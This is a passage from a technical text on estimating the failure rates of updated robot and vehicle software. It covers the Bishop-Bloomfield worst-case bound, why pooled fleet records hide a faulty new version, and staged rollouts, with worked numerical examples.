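In *A conservative theory for long-term reliability-growth prediction*, Bishop and Bloomfield (1996) derived a bound that requires only an estimate of how many faults the program had at the start, not a failure log.

Consider one fault that causes failures at a rate of r per task. If the first failure leads to a successful repair, the chance that the fault is still there after T tasks is e^(−rT). The fault therefore adds re^(−rT) to the expected failure rate. A fault that fails often has probably gone by then, and one that hardly ever fails adds little. The worst fault lies in between, at r = 1/T, where it adds 1/(eT). For N faults,

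expected failure rate ≤ N/(eT),

where e is about 2.718. With ten faults and 30,000 tasks, the bound is 1.2 in 10,000, and another 30,000 tasks would halve it.

The bound N/(eT) applies to the average failure rate. A single fault at the worst rate has a 37% chance of surviving, which makes the true failure rate 1/T, or 2.7 times the bound. If it doesn't survive, the rate is zero. N/(eT) therefore isn't comparable with the 3/n bound, which is an upper limit with 95% confidence.

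The derivation assumes that removing one fault leaves the others unchanged, that the operational profile stays the same, and that developers repair each fault at its first failure. Bishop and Bloomfield (2002), in *Worst Case Reliability Prediction Based on a Prior Estimate of Residual Defects*, relax the last assumption. If a fault causes d failures before developers repair it, the bound becomes Nd/(eT). They also show that an assessor who is unsure of N can safely use its expected value. But the bound is invalid if more than N faults turn up, as *A Survey of Software Reliability Models* (2013) also notes, and the method has no standard way to revise N when that happens.

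According to the 1996 paper, the bound agreed with a wide range of industrial and experimental data. *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile* (Bishop, 2002) applies it to a commercial teleswitch, with N set 50% higher than the number of faults found. The device's reliability dropped suddenly after about a tenth of a year of use, possibly because it moved from field trials to full operation. The bound doesn't cover such a large change in operational profile. Repairs that introduce new faults can also make the failure rate rise and fall in a sawtooth pattern, though Bishop reports that the bound should still hold over periods longer than the short-term swings in use.

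It is hard to say what N would count for a neural network. Counting weights would not work, because with a billion of them the bound would exceed 1 until the robot had completed about 370 million tasks. The number of distinct situations in which the policy fails is a more natural choice, but it depends on how finely the developer divides them. "Drops boxes while turning" could be one fault or fifty, one for each size of box. Treating it as fifty faults makes the bound fifty times weaker, but treating it as one requires a single round of fine-tuning to fix the problem for every box, which is less believable than fixing it for one size.

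Retraining can also add faults. *A Software Reliability Model Based on a Geometric Sequence of Failure Rates* (2016) assumes an infinite number of faults partly for this reason, but an infinite N makes the bound infinite and therefore useless. Even one new fault can raise the bound substantially, because the robot has had little time to reveal it. Suppose the policy with ten original faults has completed 30,000 tasks, and the latest update added one fault 1,000 tasks ago. The new fault can add up to 1/(e × 1,000), or 3.7 in 10,000, to the expected rate, which is three times the most the original ten can add together.

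Bishop's method for adjusting the bound to a new profile doesn't help here either. The adjustment depends on how much more often each segment of code runs in the new use than in testing. In one example, 99% of test runs take one of two equally long branches, while real use divides evenly between them, and the bound becomes about 17 times weaker. But a neural network typically uses all its weights at every step, whatever the robot is doing, so the bound would stay the same when a robot moved from an empty aisle to a crowded one.

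N has a clearer meaning for the hand-written code around the policy, such as emergency-stop logic. Engineers can estimate the number of faults in that code from its size and development history, as they do for other software, and repair the faults one at a time.

### Pooled field records

Companies often publish a single failure rate for a whole fleet over several years. If the policy changed during that time, the rate is an average over all the versions, weighted by how much each one worked:

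pooled rate = (n₁p₁ + n₂p₂ + … + n_kp_k) / (n₁ + n₂ + … + n_k),

where n is the number of tasks a version completed and p is its failure probability. The newest version has had the least time to work, so it counts least.

Consider again the company whose 100 robots complete 40,000 tasks a day and receive an update every month. Its first eleven versions completed 13.2 million tasks with 13 failures, or about 1 in a million. The twelfth version has been running for three days and has failed 6 times in 120,000 tasks:

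| Record | Tasks | Failures | Rate per million tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Versions 1 to 11 | 13.2 million | 13 | 1.0 |
| Version 12 | 120,000 | 6 | 50 |
| All versions together | 13.32 million | 19 | 1.4 |

The pooled rate has risen only from 1.0 to 1.4 in a million, which looks like an ordinary fluctuation. A confidence limit doesn't reveal the problem either. The usual 95% upper bound on the pooled rate is 2.1 in a million, and version 12's failure rate is 24 times that bound. Even if the company left version 12 running for the whole month, the pooled rate would be only about 5 in a million.

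Separating the versions makes the problem obvious. At the old rate, the company would have expected 0.12 failures in three days, and the chance of six or more would have been a few in a billion.

Pooling is also misleading when the newest version has had no failures. If version 12 had completed its 120,000 tasks without a failure, the pooled record would give an upper bound of about 1.6 failures per million tasks, while version 12's own trials would support a bound no lower than 25 per million.

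A pooled rate fairly describes how much harm the fleet did over the period, but it doesn't describe the version running now. It can be a starting point for estimating how good a typical version is, which is the purpose of hierarchical models.

This is hard to check from the public records of self-driving fleets. According to Hong and colleagues, California's disengagement reports give the car, date, place and cause of each event, and each car's monthly mileage. These details don't include the software version. An outside analyst can calculate Waymo's rate for a month or a car but not for a release, so the 224 disengagements in 2.7 million miles give an average rate across all the software the cars ran in those two years.

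Zhao and colleagues mention one argument for using a constant rate anyway. If simple safeguards prevent nearly all accidents, the vehicle's overall safety might stay roughly the same while the learned part changes. An earlier study also found that crash rates looked constant over time. Zhao and colleagues don't think this justifies assuming a constant rate, partly because a changed policy exposes the safeguards to different situations.

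Pan and colleagues ask for field records that link every failure to the system's version, its operating conditions and the amount of use. The amount of use is easy to forget, but nobody can estimate version 12's failure rate from six failures without knowing how many tasks it completed.

### Staged release

A developer can install the newest version on a few robots first to collect evidence about it while limiting the harm it could do. *Staged rollouts become safety evidence* (Sanghi, 2026) describes this practice for vehicle software. The developer divides the fleet into groups and releases the update to the next group only if it stays within set limits. If it exceeds a limit, the developer pauses the release or returns the affected vehicles to the earlier software. A United Nations regulation requires car makers to have a system for managing updates, but not to release them in stages.

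Sanghi's limits include measures that respond quickly, such as how often the software restarts and how long it takes to process each set of sensor readings. An update can work correctly and still run too slowly on one type of hardware. The resulting dropouts look random across a whole fleet but are easier to recognise in a small group. The developer also has to record which vehicles were eligible for the update, which installed it, and what happened next. Those records provide a separate count for each version, which a pooled rate lacks.

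The company with 100 robots could release version 12 in four stages over a month:

| Robots with the new version | Days | Total tasks so far | Upper bound if nothing has failed | Chance that a version failing once in 10,000 tasks gets this far without a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 4,000 | 7.5 in 10,000 | 67% |
| 10 | 5 | 24,000 | 1.3 in 10,000 | 9% |
| 50 | 5 | 124,000 | 2.4 in 100,000 | Less than 0.001% |
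| 100 | 15 | 724,000 | 4.1 in a million | Practically zero |

Installing the update on every robot immediately would give a slightly better bound on the failure rate, 2.5 in a million, by the end of the month. But if the new version failed once in 1,000 tasks, the whole fleet would have about 40 failures on the first day. Two robots would have about one failure a day, and the developer could stop the release after the first one.

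The developer can use the bound after each stage without correcting for checking repeatedly. The first false bound can appear only if the version passes enough tasks to produce it despite its true failure rate, which has at most a 5% chance of happening. Any later false bound would require the version to have passed those same tasks, so checking again does not raise the 5% limit.

The bounds on the failure rate depend on which robots receive the new version first. A cautious developer might choose two that work behind a fence, which protects people but provides little evidence about failures in crowded aisles. A reasonable compromise is to start with the fenced robots, exclude those initial tasks from the count, and then choose later groups at random from the whole fleet.

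Random groups also allow a direct comparison, because the other robots still run the old version in the same weeks and on the same kinds of work. In the third stage, each version completes 100,000 tasks, which is enough to rule out a rise in the near-miss rate to about 2.2% if the old rate is 2%. The calculation treats the tasks as independent, so the developer should check how much the robots differ from one another and expect to need more tasks if they differ a lot.
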